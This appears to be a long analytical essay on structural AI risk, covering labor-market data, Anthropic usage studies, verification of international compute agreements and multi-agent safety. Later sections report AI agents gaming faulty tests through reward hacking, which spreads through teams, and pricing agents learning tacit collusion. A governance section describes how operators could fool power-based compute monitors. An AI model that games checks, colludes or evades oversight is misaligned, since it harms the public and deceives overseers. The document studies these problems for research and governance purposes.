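Surveying users helps a little. For the June report, Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to samples of their use without exposing individual records. Those who delegated the most work were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and prospects of finding a new job. They also reported learning as much as everyone else, though Anthropic rightly says this doesn't rule out an erosion of skills. About 10% of all respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs within a year, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing a job above 60%. The sample was skewed, with about 30% of respondents working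 in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women.

Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, published in November, found effects that usage logs can't capture, because a junior analyst who is never hired has no work conversations to log. Some of the most valuable uses of AI described in the interviews also came from reorganizing roles around it, which no single chat would show.

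### Official figures show the outcome but not the cause

Government statistics cover the whole economy but don't separate AI's effects from other causes. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times article *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

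This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but it is weak evidence for their argument. If total income grows by 6% and pay by 4%, labor's share falls from 50% to about 49% even though workers are earning more. An AI boom could cause such a fall by enriching chipmakers, without replacing any workers. Labor's share doesn't show how much of the remaining income went to AI systems doing people's work, which Kulveit and colleagues want economists to start tracking.

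About a quarter of businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The survey covers customers of every developer, unlike any one company's logs. But it counts a bakery that drafts one email a week with AI the same as an insurer that settles most of its claims with AI agents.

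Usage data and employment data are more useful together. Anthropic's economists combined them to compare unemployment in occupations with high and low exposure to Claude, but they had to treat everyone in an occupation as equally exposed. Wilmers and colleagues followed individual Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Managers also began to look more for judgment and autonomy in new hires than for technical knowledge. The study was possible because Anthropic held both the usage records and the personnel files. For other employers, the developer has the usage records but the employer has the personnel files.

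OpenAI has shown another way to connect use with outcomes. In 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, studying their conversations and asking them about their lives. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. Since participants chose how much to use it, the study doesn't show that heavy use made them lonely, but it did measure loneliness and dependence, which usage logs don't record.

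### Who gets to look

Developers decide which of these figures to publish. Tamkin and colleagues admit that companies face competitive pressure not to publish usage data, even when the public would benefit, because rivals can learn from it. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an unflattering study of its own product. But no rule requires it to repeat the study, and in mid-November Anthropic's public dashboard for the index still showed an update date of June 26.

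In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot that let outside researchers choose which questions to ask of its usage data (Anthropic, 2026). Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each analyzed about 250,000 conversations. A researcher wrote a question, Claude answered it for every conversation, and the researcher saw only the resulting categories and their percentages. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, confidential company information, accuracy and anything that would help people break its rules. Otherwise, the teams were free to publish findings that Anthropic disliked.

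The Stanford team's results show why questions from outside researchers matter. In more than half of conversations, the team found, people delegated something that affected others or was hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. Both findings bear on how much influence people keep, and neither can be inferred from the index's division into automation and augmentation.

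Anthropic's staff can reword a question many times over several weeks. Repeated privacy reviews would have made that impractical for the three outside teams, so they tested their questions on a public collection of chats, which contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, and nobody could read the conversations to find the errors. In each study, Anthropic also changed or removed some categories (fewer than 5%) that described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones.

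For structural risk, the larger gap was that Anthropic left its Team, Enterprise and API customers out of the sample. The researchers saw individual subscribers and free users but not the companies that connect Claude to their own software. If employers are replacing people with AI, much of the evidence will be in the business customers' usage data.

Privacy is the best reason for moving slowly. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) concluded that Clio's layers of protection are not enough to keep users' data safe, and that the pilot's privacy audit, in which testers failed to identify anyone, is inconclusive. More detailed data would make research on jobs and dependence more useful, but it would also make leaks more damaging.

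A national statistics office may be better placed than a university team to manage that trade-off. Such offices already hold confidential payroll records under laws that punish disclosure, and they could receive aggregate usage by industry from several developers, in categories they define. Data from more than one developer are needed because when an insurer switches from Claude to Gemini, Anthropic's data show less automation in insurance and Google's show more, even if nothing has changed for the insurer's clerks.

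## Can technical governance research reduce structural risk?

A statistics office that collected usage data from several developers would need to check that the figures were accurate and complete without reading anyone's conversations. How to do this is largely an engineering question, and it belongs to *technical AI governance*, the engineering and research that lets institutions measure, verify and enforce rules about AI. DeepMind's stronger reason for leaving out structural risk was that the remedies need new norms or institutions. Engineers can't create those institutions, but they may be able to build the tools the institutions would need.

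### Six capacities and four targets

The 33 co-authors of the field's survey, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, sort its unsolved problems by what a government, auditor or outside researcher needs to be able to do. They list six such capacities:

- *Assessment*: evaluating an AI system and its effects on society.
- *Access*: examining models, data and usage records from outside without exposing private information.
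- *Verification*: checking whether a developer's claims are true.
- *Security*: protecting models and chips from theft and tampering.
- *Operationalization*: turning a principle or a law into a precise technical requirement.
- *Ecosystem monitoring*: following how AI and its effects are changing.

The first four apply separately to data, computing power, models and algorithms, and deployment. Verifying data, for example, means confirming what a developer trained on, while verifying computing power means confirming where a chip is and what it is running. Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring cover all four targets together. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers was an example of access to deployment data, and DeepMind's idea of regulating models to fuzzy specifications would come under operationalization.

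According to Reuel and colleagues, technical governance research can identify where rules are needed, inform the choice between them, or make it possible to enforce rules that would otherwise be unenforceable. They exclude research that directly makes an AI system safer, so a company could spend heavily on alignment and contribute nothing to this field. They also connect the field to structural risk, suggesting that a race in which developers sacrifice safety may call for technical mechanisms. Allan Dafoe, who later co-wrote DeepMind's plan, had listed races between developers as a governance problem in a 2018 research agenda, along with job losses and inequality.

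### Checking a limit on training

Suppose two rival countries agree that no developer in either will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the level above which a US executive order once required developers to report training runs. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40% of that, reaching the limit takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. That many chips would be hard to run unnoticed, so most proposals rely on measuring computing power rather than something easier to hide, such as ideas.

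*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how to check such an agreement. The paper divides the task in two: inspectors must confirm that the work a developer declares is what it actually ran, and that it ran no undeclared work, either in known data centers or in hidden ones.

If the operator of a site with 50,000 chips declared that they all run inference (answering customers' requests), inspectors could ask for records of the work and rerun a random sample on a small cluster that both countries have secured. If the operator had faked 1% of the records, rerunning 300 randomly chosen records would expose at least one fake about 95% of the time, provided that honest work gives the same result each time. Inference often gives slightly different results when rerun, and Baker and colleagues discuss ways to control this variation.

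Reruns show that the declared work is genuine, but the operator could also be doing undeclared work. A power meter helps detect undeclared training. Thousands of chips training one model compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, repeating this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method, based on a technique from passive sonar, for finding the cycle even when its speed varies. In simulated data, the method used readings from a meter outside the operator's control to detect at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a 1% false alarm rate. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

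### How to cheat

An operator can make the rhythm of training less regular by varying the amount of work in each cycle. Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises, and only an extreme version of this one worked. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required roughly two to almost four times as much computing power to produce an equally good model. The meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off.

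The operator could also leave the schedule unchanged and exploit uncertainty about energy use. Suppose the declared work could legitimately use anything from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours. An operator who does it with 80 can secretly use another 20 for other computing and keep the total within the expected range. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes from measurements on Nvidia chips that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, partly because some number formats use far less energy per operation than others. The limit becomes much tighter when inspectors can rerun the declared work and measure how much energy it should take.

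An operator could also tamper with the baseline that inspectors use to detect forbidden training. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current a chip draws when it is idle, running inference or training a model. A monitor that learned only from idling and inference, which were permitted, flagged at least 99.9% of the intervals containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the baseline, the monitor learns that training is normal and raises no alarm later.

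An operator could also move training to sites that inspectors don't monitor. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes exempting sites with too few chips for a large training run, but notes that better methods of training across many small sites could undermine the exemption. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at known sites and 40% at hidden ones, a cheat who can use either has about a 40% chance of being caught.

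Even with perfect inspection, a limit on computing operations would be an imperfect limit on danger, because developers can build more capable models within it as algorithms improve. Rules about the model itself are harder to check. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that testing how a model behaves isn't enough to confirm what governments want to know about it.

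### Which parts exist

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself:

| Layer | What it could reveal | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | A record of what each chip ran | The other side must trust the chip and its supplier |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Nobody has built and vetted suitable devices |
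| Power meters and other sensors | Computing that doesn't add up | Tests so far are small or simulated |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that staff know about | Staff may be few or loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent stories | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and plans | Evidence is hard to show to others |

The last three could start fairly soon, since governments have used them in other fields. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the first three until much more research is done, although some chips already have security features that might serve as a starting point.

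Research on the sensors has progressed. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues listed as an open problem whether anyone could recognize training from its traces in the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that no published study had measured how often detecting training from power use gives false alarms. Six months later, Kimpson and colleagues published such rates. But their evidence comes from a model of a data center, and the experiment on electrical current measured individual chips instead of a working site. Work on network taps is at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a device that would record a cluster's traffic for later checking.

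### What a check does to a race

In the earlier game between two firms, racing gained a firm 4 points whatever its rival did, so any fine above 4 points made caution the better choice, assuming the regulator always caught the racer. If the regulator catches a racing firm half the time, the fine has to exceed 8 points. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 40, and if it has no way of checking, no fine is large enough. At the 87% detection rate for the best disguise, a fine of 5 points is still just enough.

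Detection matters just as much when rivals make promises to each other with no regulator above them. A's promise to be cautious as long as B was cautious held if each round had at least a 50% chance of leading to another, assuming that A noticed cheating at once. If A's check catches cheating only half the time, the required chance rises to 67%, and if it catches cheating one time in ten, to 91%. So a poor check is still worth having if the firms expect to compete for a long time.

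False alarms can destroy an agreement. Suppose inspectors watch 100 sites, and each honest site has a 0.1% chance per day of setting off the alarm. The inspectors would get a false alarm about every ten days. If one party responded to each alarm by racing, the agreement would probably not last a month. An alarm therefore has to lead to a closer look, such as rerunning that site's work, and the parties have to agree beforehand on who may look and how quickly.

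### A machine for finding common ground

Verification helps parties who already know what they want to agree on, but it doesn't help a country decide how much automation to accept. People disagree about that, and no company has the standing to choose for them. Kulveit and colleagues called for faster and more representative democratic procedures, and a team at Google DeepMind has tested a tool that might contribute to them.

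Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described the "Habermas Machine" in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people can reach legitimate agreement through free and equal discussion. Their experiments had 5,734 participants.

Participants in Britain, in groups of about five, privately wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election among the drafts and showed the group the leading statements. Members wrote criticisms, and the system revised the statement in response.

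For comparison, the researchers picked one participant at random in some groups to write the group's statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the process. The revised statements gave weight to the minority's objections while still following the majority. The team found similar results in an online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to resemble the British population.

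A 56% preference is modestly above the 50% that indifference would produce, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The machine's greater advantage is that it could serve thousands of groups at once, while skilled mediators are scarce.

The experiment shows little about real politics. The participants were mostly strangers with nothing to lose by conceding a point, and no lobbyists or party leaders took part. The machine did not check facts, so a group could unite around a false belief. Most importantly, a group that endorses a statement has not decided anything. Even if a thousand groups agreed that accountants who lose their jobs to AI deserve compensation, the legislature could ignore them. The machine would not help the two firms in the race, because they already agree that mutual caution is better.

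It also matters who owns the mediator. If one company's model drafts every group's statement, a slight slant in the drafts affects all the groups in the same direction, as with the single assistant that teaches every student. An assembly could reduce this risk by using models from several companies or by letting members enter their own drafts in the election.

### Who does the work and who pays

Most of this research comes from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. Baker and colleagues, who found only a handful of papers on verifying rules for frontier AI between 2023 and 2025, work mainly at RAND, a policy research organization, though their group includes Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. Kimpson is at the University of Melbourne and MATS, a research training program. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent premature superintelligence, has drafted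 an agreement (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of training. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues examined how the two countries could check each other's commitments and concluded that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing.

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is offering grants under its *Scaling Trust* call for proposals, which covers open-source tools for negotiation and verification between AI agents, as well as fundamental research. This work is closer to multi-agent safety than to inspecting data centers. Baker and colleagues want government AI institutes, philanthropists and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to fund more research, along with pilot projects and contests to break the proposed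 devices.

Developers have contributed less than their expertise would allow. Two of the survey's 33 co-authors worked at Hugging Face and one at Cohere's research lab, but none listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as an affiliation. When employees of the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, OpenAI said it hoped to help build the tools they had asked for, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

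Anthropic has gone further on access. Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators and called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, according to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with them. Embedded evaluators can notice things that a power meter can't measure, such as staff quietly skipping a safety test. But they see only what happens at companies that let them in, and Anthropic can currently ask them to leave.

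### Tools without a treaty

Better measurement tools won't make a government sign an agreement it doesn't want, or settle a dispute over which country ends up ahead. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use threats to get a mutual one.

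Nuclear history suggests that political will can come first and the technical tools can follow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how experts used a detector to tell the missiles apart by their neutrons. But the detector relied on well-understood physics, and there is no equivalent way to measure whether an AI system will turn out to be harmful.

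The objection has two good replies. First, states may refuse to limit themselves because they can't check on their rivals, so the lack of tools is one cause of the lack of will. Second, political will can appear suddenly. Baker and colleagues mention the rapid cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the September 11 attacks. If a disaster involving AI had the same effect, governments would have only months to write an agreement, and it would be too late to start designing network taps. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes the same case when it recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to prepare verification measures, which it says creates "option value".

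### The same tools in other hands

Reuel and colleagues warn that chips designed to reveal the largest training runs could also let a government spy on people who use them for legitimate purposes. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power, which would make it a cause of structural risk as well as a remedy. They propose limiting checks to operations that use thousands of chips, inspecting the monitoring devices themselves, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

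A power meter outside a building can show roughly whether someone is training a model inside, while a tap on the network could expose the model, its data and its users' messages. The less intrusive tool is also easier to fool, so every gain in certainty means some loss of privacy. That loss grows steeply if governments want to control ideas instead of computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could misuse its methods and that its analysis could help evaders, but judges the added risk small enough to accept. That may be right for one paper, but it is a weaker defense for a government that builds the whole system, because a new government could inherit it after an election.

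### Developers as builders of their own oversight

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to companies deciding how the industry should restrain itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to go public. A leading company gains if everyone slows down while it is ahead. It could also favor a form of verification that suits its own data centers and burdens smaller rivals, or one that looks strict but misses what the company itself does. Karpf would therefore leave the pace to regulation.

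But outsiders can't do all of this work without the companies. Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate a data center because they had no measurements from a real one. A developer could let them attach a meter to the power supply of a working site, disguise some of its training runs, and allow them to publish how often they detected those runs. This would take the company little effort and would not involve making decisions on society's behalf. A company with bad motives could still bias the test by choosing disguises that are easy to detect, so the researchers or a rival developer should choose them.

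## Does multi-agent safety research bring structural risk back into technical scope?

Power meters and network taps would help governments check what developers do, but they would not show what AI agents do to one another. Shah and colleagues describe structural risk as harm from "multi-agent dynamics", where the agents can be people, organizations or AI systems. If the agents are companies or voters, the remedies are mostly political. But AI agents now trade, negotiate and write code together, and engineers design the channels they use. DeepMind's reasons for leaving structural risk out of a technical plan are weaker for these interactions between AI agents.

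### From one assistant to many

DeepMind's plan puts most failures of multi-multi alignment under structural risk. The idea of multi-multi alignment comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), which calls it multi/multi delegation. ARCHES classifies delegation to AI by the number of people and then the number of AI systems. One person with one assistant is single/single delegation, a committee that shares one system is multi/single, and an investor with ten trading agents is single/multi. A city full of self-driving cars, each with its own passenger, is multi/multi.

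Most safety research at the time concerned the single/single case, which Critch and Krueger expected to be short-lived. Once one group can direct a powerful AI reliably, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also want to sell copies, and rivals will want to build their own.

Perhaps people could deal with the problems of multi/multi delegation, in which many people delegate to many AI systems, when they arose. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the danger. As evidence against waiting, Critch and Krueger cited the 2010 stock market crash, which competing trading programs produced within minutes, and the First World War, in which generals had machine guns before they had tactics for them. They didn't try to settle which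 precedent was better, but they recommended working out the technical problems in advance, because pessimism is most useful when it helps people prevent the outcome they fear.

Some of their suggestions are mathematical, such as *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program to play a game on their behalf and neither wants to replace it after seeing the other's. Suppose the two firms that both raced, although both preferred caution, each submit a program that chooses caution if the other firm's program is an exact copy of itself, and races otherwise. Both firms get 10 points. If firm A switches to any other program, B's program races, and A gets at most 6. The same is true for B, so neither firm gains by switching, and the race ends without a regulator.

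The solution works for firms only if they really hand the decision over to their agents. An AI company's pace depends on managers, investors and governments, and nobody can read their minds as one program can read another's code, so the solution doesn't extend from the agents to the companies that own them.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The fullest survey of what can go wrong among agents is by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Seven of its 44 co-authors listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation. They describe three ways for a group of agents to fail:

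- *Miscoordination*: the agents want the same thing but act in incompatible ways.
- *Conflict*: the agents want different things, and they end up with a result that some could have improved on at no cost to the others.
- *Collusion*: the agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small driving experiment on miscoordination. They trained one model on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Models without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The two trained models failed in 31 of 40, although each followed its own country's rules. By contrast, the assistants that each held three restaurant tables for their users were in conflict, since everyone could have eaten if each assistant had held only one.

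Better agents will probably miscoordinate less, because they will communicate better. But Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because these problems come from the agents' goals. Aligning each agent with its user doesn't prevent conflict if the users' interests clash. So a developer can't assume that progress on single models will make groups of them safe.

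They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

| Risk factor | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't | A buyer's agent bluffs about its budget, and a sale both sides wanted falls through |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or link changes the whole group | Agents summarize one another's summaries until an error becomes accepted fact |
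| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors bad behavior | Owners keep whichever negotiating agent bullies best |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents react to one another's reactions | Trading programs sell because others are selling |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can't get out of them | An automated system retaliates after a false alarm |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Several safe models together do what none could do alone |
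| Multi-agent security | Links between agents give attackers new routes | A malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent |

Several of these problems have long existed among people. But engineers can simulate a thousand agents, change one link between them and run the simulation again, which nobody can do with a thousand companies.

### DeepMind's market for agents

In December 2025, eight months after DeepMind's plan, five of the company's researchers published a safety proposal for the kind of system the plan had set aside. One of them, Sébastien Krier, had also worked on the plan and on the survey of multi-agent risks. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this *patchwork AGI*. For example, a group of agents might produce a financial report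 that none of them could produce alone. One agent would take the order, send a second to find company filings, have a third extract the figures and a fourth analyze them, and then write up the result.

A developer that tested each agent separately would not notice when such a network became dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the network itself for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member could solve alone, or that form a stable core with growing resources.

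Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defense: rules for the market in which agents trade, minimum standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. The first layer builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, which classified agent economies by whether they are designed or arise spontaneously, and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. Without intervention, agents would probably form an unplanned economy with no boundary between it and the human one. Tomašev and colleagues want a designed market with controls on every channel in and out.

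Each agent would need a cryptographic identity that links it to a legal owner before it could trade. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity became abnormal, which could interrupt a price spiral among agents that trade electricity. The exact triggers would stay secret, since capable agents would otherwise learn to stay just below them. The market could also charge for side effects. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates slows everyone's searches, so it would pay a higher fee than an agent that adds something new.

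The proposal also addresses a race to the bottom. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so an agent that runs them may lose work to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues would have the market certify safe agents so that those agents can charge more. A market operator can change the payoffs for every participant at once, as Facebook could for Polish political parties.

Most of this is still a design. Tomašev and colleagues admit that many of the measures need development, and that the market is useful only if it affects the outside world, which also lets it cause harm there. Human approval of important actions may fail if agents send too many requests. Tomašev and colleagues make a good case that a network could still be easier to govern than a single powerful model, because overseers can record transactions but can't yet reliably read a model's reasoning. That advantage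 lasts only while agents' owners use the supervised market. If another market has lower fees and fewer checks, owners have the same incentive to switch that the utilities had to dismiss their engineers.

### Two gas stations

Tomašev and colleagues note that pricing algorithms can learn to hold prices above the competitive level without communicating, by watching the market. For example, suppose two gas stations on opposite sides of a road sell a total of 10,000 gallons a day, whatever the price. At equal prices they split the sales, and if one is cheaper it sells 9,500 gallons.

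Competition would push the profit margin down to 2 cents a gallon, which earns each station $100 a day. Neither gains by going lower, since 9,500 gallons at 1 cent earns only $95. If both kept a margin of 10 cents, each would earn $500, but either could earn $855 by cutting its margin to 9 cents while its rival stayed at 10.

Now each owner installs an agent, tells it to maximize profit and lets it learn by trial and error. Every morning it sees yesterday's prices and sets today's. Sometimes one agent tries 9 cents and makes an extra $355. The next day its rival drops to 2 cents, and both earn $100 a day until prices recover, say five days later. The price war costs each $2,000 compared with staying at 10 cents. After enough price wars, both agents leave the price at 10 cents, and drivers pay $800 a day more than they would under competition.

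The agents have found a strategy of punishing each other for cheating, which would also let two AI developers keep a promise of caution. Here the strategy harms the public, and the agents follow it without the agreement that cartel law usually requires.

Neither agent is faulty, since each does what its owner asked and responds sensibly to the other. With only two stations, one agent that always charged the competitive price would end the high prices, so the case doesn't strictly pass DeepMind's counterfactual test. But an owner who made that switch would give up $400 a day and would have no reason to think the existing agent needed fixing.

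Testing one agent alone would be misleading. Against a simulated rival that always charges 10 cents, the agent would quickly undercut it and look competitive. The tester has to run two learning agents together for a long time, in a market where the competitive price is known, and then force one to cut its price for a day. If the other retaliates and prices then climb back, the high prices are probably due to collusion and not just poor learning.

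Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, propose doing this systematically. Researchers would state which rules of interaction they think produce a harm, try to reproduce the harm from those rules in a simulation, test remedies there and compare the results with real deployments. They would vary what agents can see, who moves first, how much agents remember and whether they are all copies of one model. If prices fall when the agents can't remember past price wars, memory is part of the cause. The problem extends beyond simple pricing programs. Pierucci and colleagues report that, in simulated markets, agents built on language models have learned to divide up the customers without being told to collude.

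Pierucci and colleagues cite evidence that telling agents not to collude may fail when collusion is profitable, while enforcement from outside the agents can work. Another option is to change what the agents see. If a station could hide a price cut from its rival for a week, it would gain $2,485 before the price war began, more than the $2,000 the war would cost it, so high prices would be unstable. But drivers need to see the prices, and the rival's agent can read the same sign.

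Tomašev and colleagues propose searching transactions for signs of price-fixing and requiring agents to post a bond before high-stakes work. Collusion earns each station an extra $12,000 in a 30-day month, so if the monitor catches half of such cases, the bond has to exceed $24,000 to deter it. But under their scheme, an agent loses its bond only if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently, and an agent that has merely learned to avoid price wars has done neither. To cover this case, the rule would have to penalize outcomes, such as prices staying far above cost for months, regardless of fault. It would then need a way to spare stations whose costs had risen.

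Hammond and colleagues include Germany's retail gasoline market among their examples of algorithmic collusion, so the risk isn't confined to simulations.

### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another while cooperating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six leading models. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test cases, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

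In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, which an automatic check labeled accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. He traced the rise to one sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When agents in teams had an empty record and did not read the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

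In later rounds, 94% of agents whose record showed an accepted cheat by a teammate also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment with several models, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated anyway, probably because it showed them code that passed. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. Most of that difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

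Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each network, and let each agent see the work of six neighbors. No submission was labeled as accepted. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

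Warnings worked best early. After a warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it. Tomašev and Joel Leibo, another DeepMind researcher, co-wrote a September 2026 study of research agents. Vaid says it found that some agents reported a cheat to the group but had no way to stop it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to get an acceptance reversed.

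These experiments don't fit neatly into DeepMind's categories. An agent that breaks a rule in its own instructions is misaligned, which is in scope. But Shah and colleagues write that one can assess misalignment on a given input by examining the model alone, whereas structural risks require looking at the wider setting. In these experiments, the same model with the same rule was mostly honest in one setting and mostly dishonest in another. The distinction still holds if the team's record counts as part of the input. Developers would then test each model with other agents' graded work in view, as Vaid suggests, and the problem would again be part of ordinary alignment research.

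One result supports that approach. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If better training can produce that behavior, a developer can fix much of the problem one model at a time. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and he mentions another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All his tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most experiments. How often cheating starts and spreads in real workplaces is still unknown.

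### How far the engineering reaches

Researchers can now test interacting agents for collusion and contagion, and they have proposed hidden tests, agent identities, bonds and circuit breakers as remedies. DeepMind could once have defended leaving structural risk out of its plan by pointing out that nobody knew what to build, but for interacting agents that is no longer a good defense. Some of these remedies may fail, but so may much of the plan's work on misuse and misalignment.

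On the narrower view, only the part of structural risk that runs through software returns to technical work. A circuit breaker can stop agents from driving up the price of electricity, but it won't make a government need its citizens' taxes, stop two countries from racing to build superintelligence or get an insurer to train junior clerks. Tomašev and colleagues draw much the same line. They place their fourth layer, which covers liability, insurance, limits on monopoly and international agreements, outside the market's code because the market needs an authority it can't supply for itself.

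Critch and Krueger give reasons to doubt that the two parts stay separate. They imagine Alice, who starts a blog to bring customers to her small business. Her competitors hire a company that writes for search engines, so she lets the company choose her layout, then her headlines, and finally write everything. Nobody colludes and no protocol fails, but Alice no longer has a role. Critch and Krueger want researchers to look for *human-compatible equilibria*, meaning roles in which nobody would gain by replacing the person with an AI. A customer who pays only if the other party is human would create such an equilibrium.

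Such roles may be scarce, partly because programs can inspect one another's code but can't inspect a person's mind. Work that helps agents trust one another could therefore make people less attractive to deal with. Critch and Krueger warn that the research could produce populations of AI systems that cooperate very well with each other but badly with humans. In the extreme case, autonomous companies would supply one another with everything they need, and people would have nothing left to bargain with. Engineers who meant only to stop agents from cheating one another would then have contributed to gradual disempowerment.

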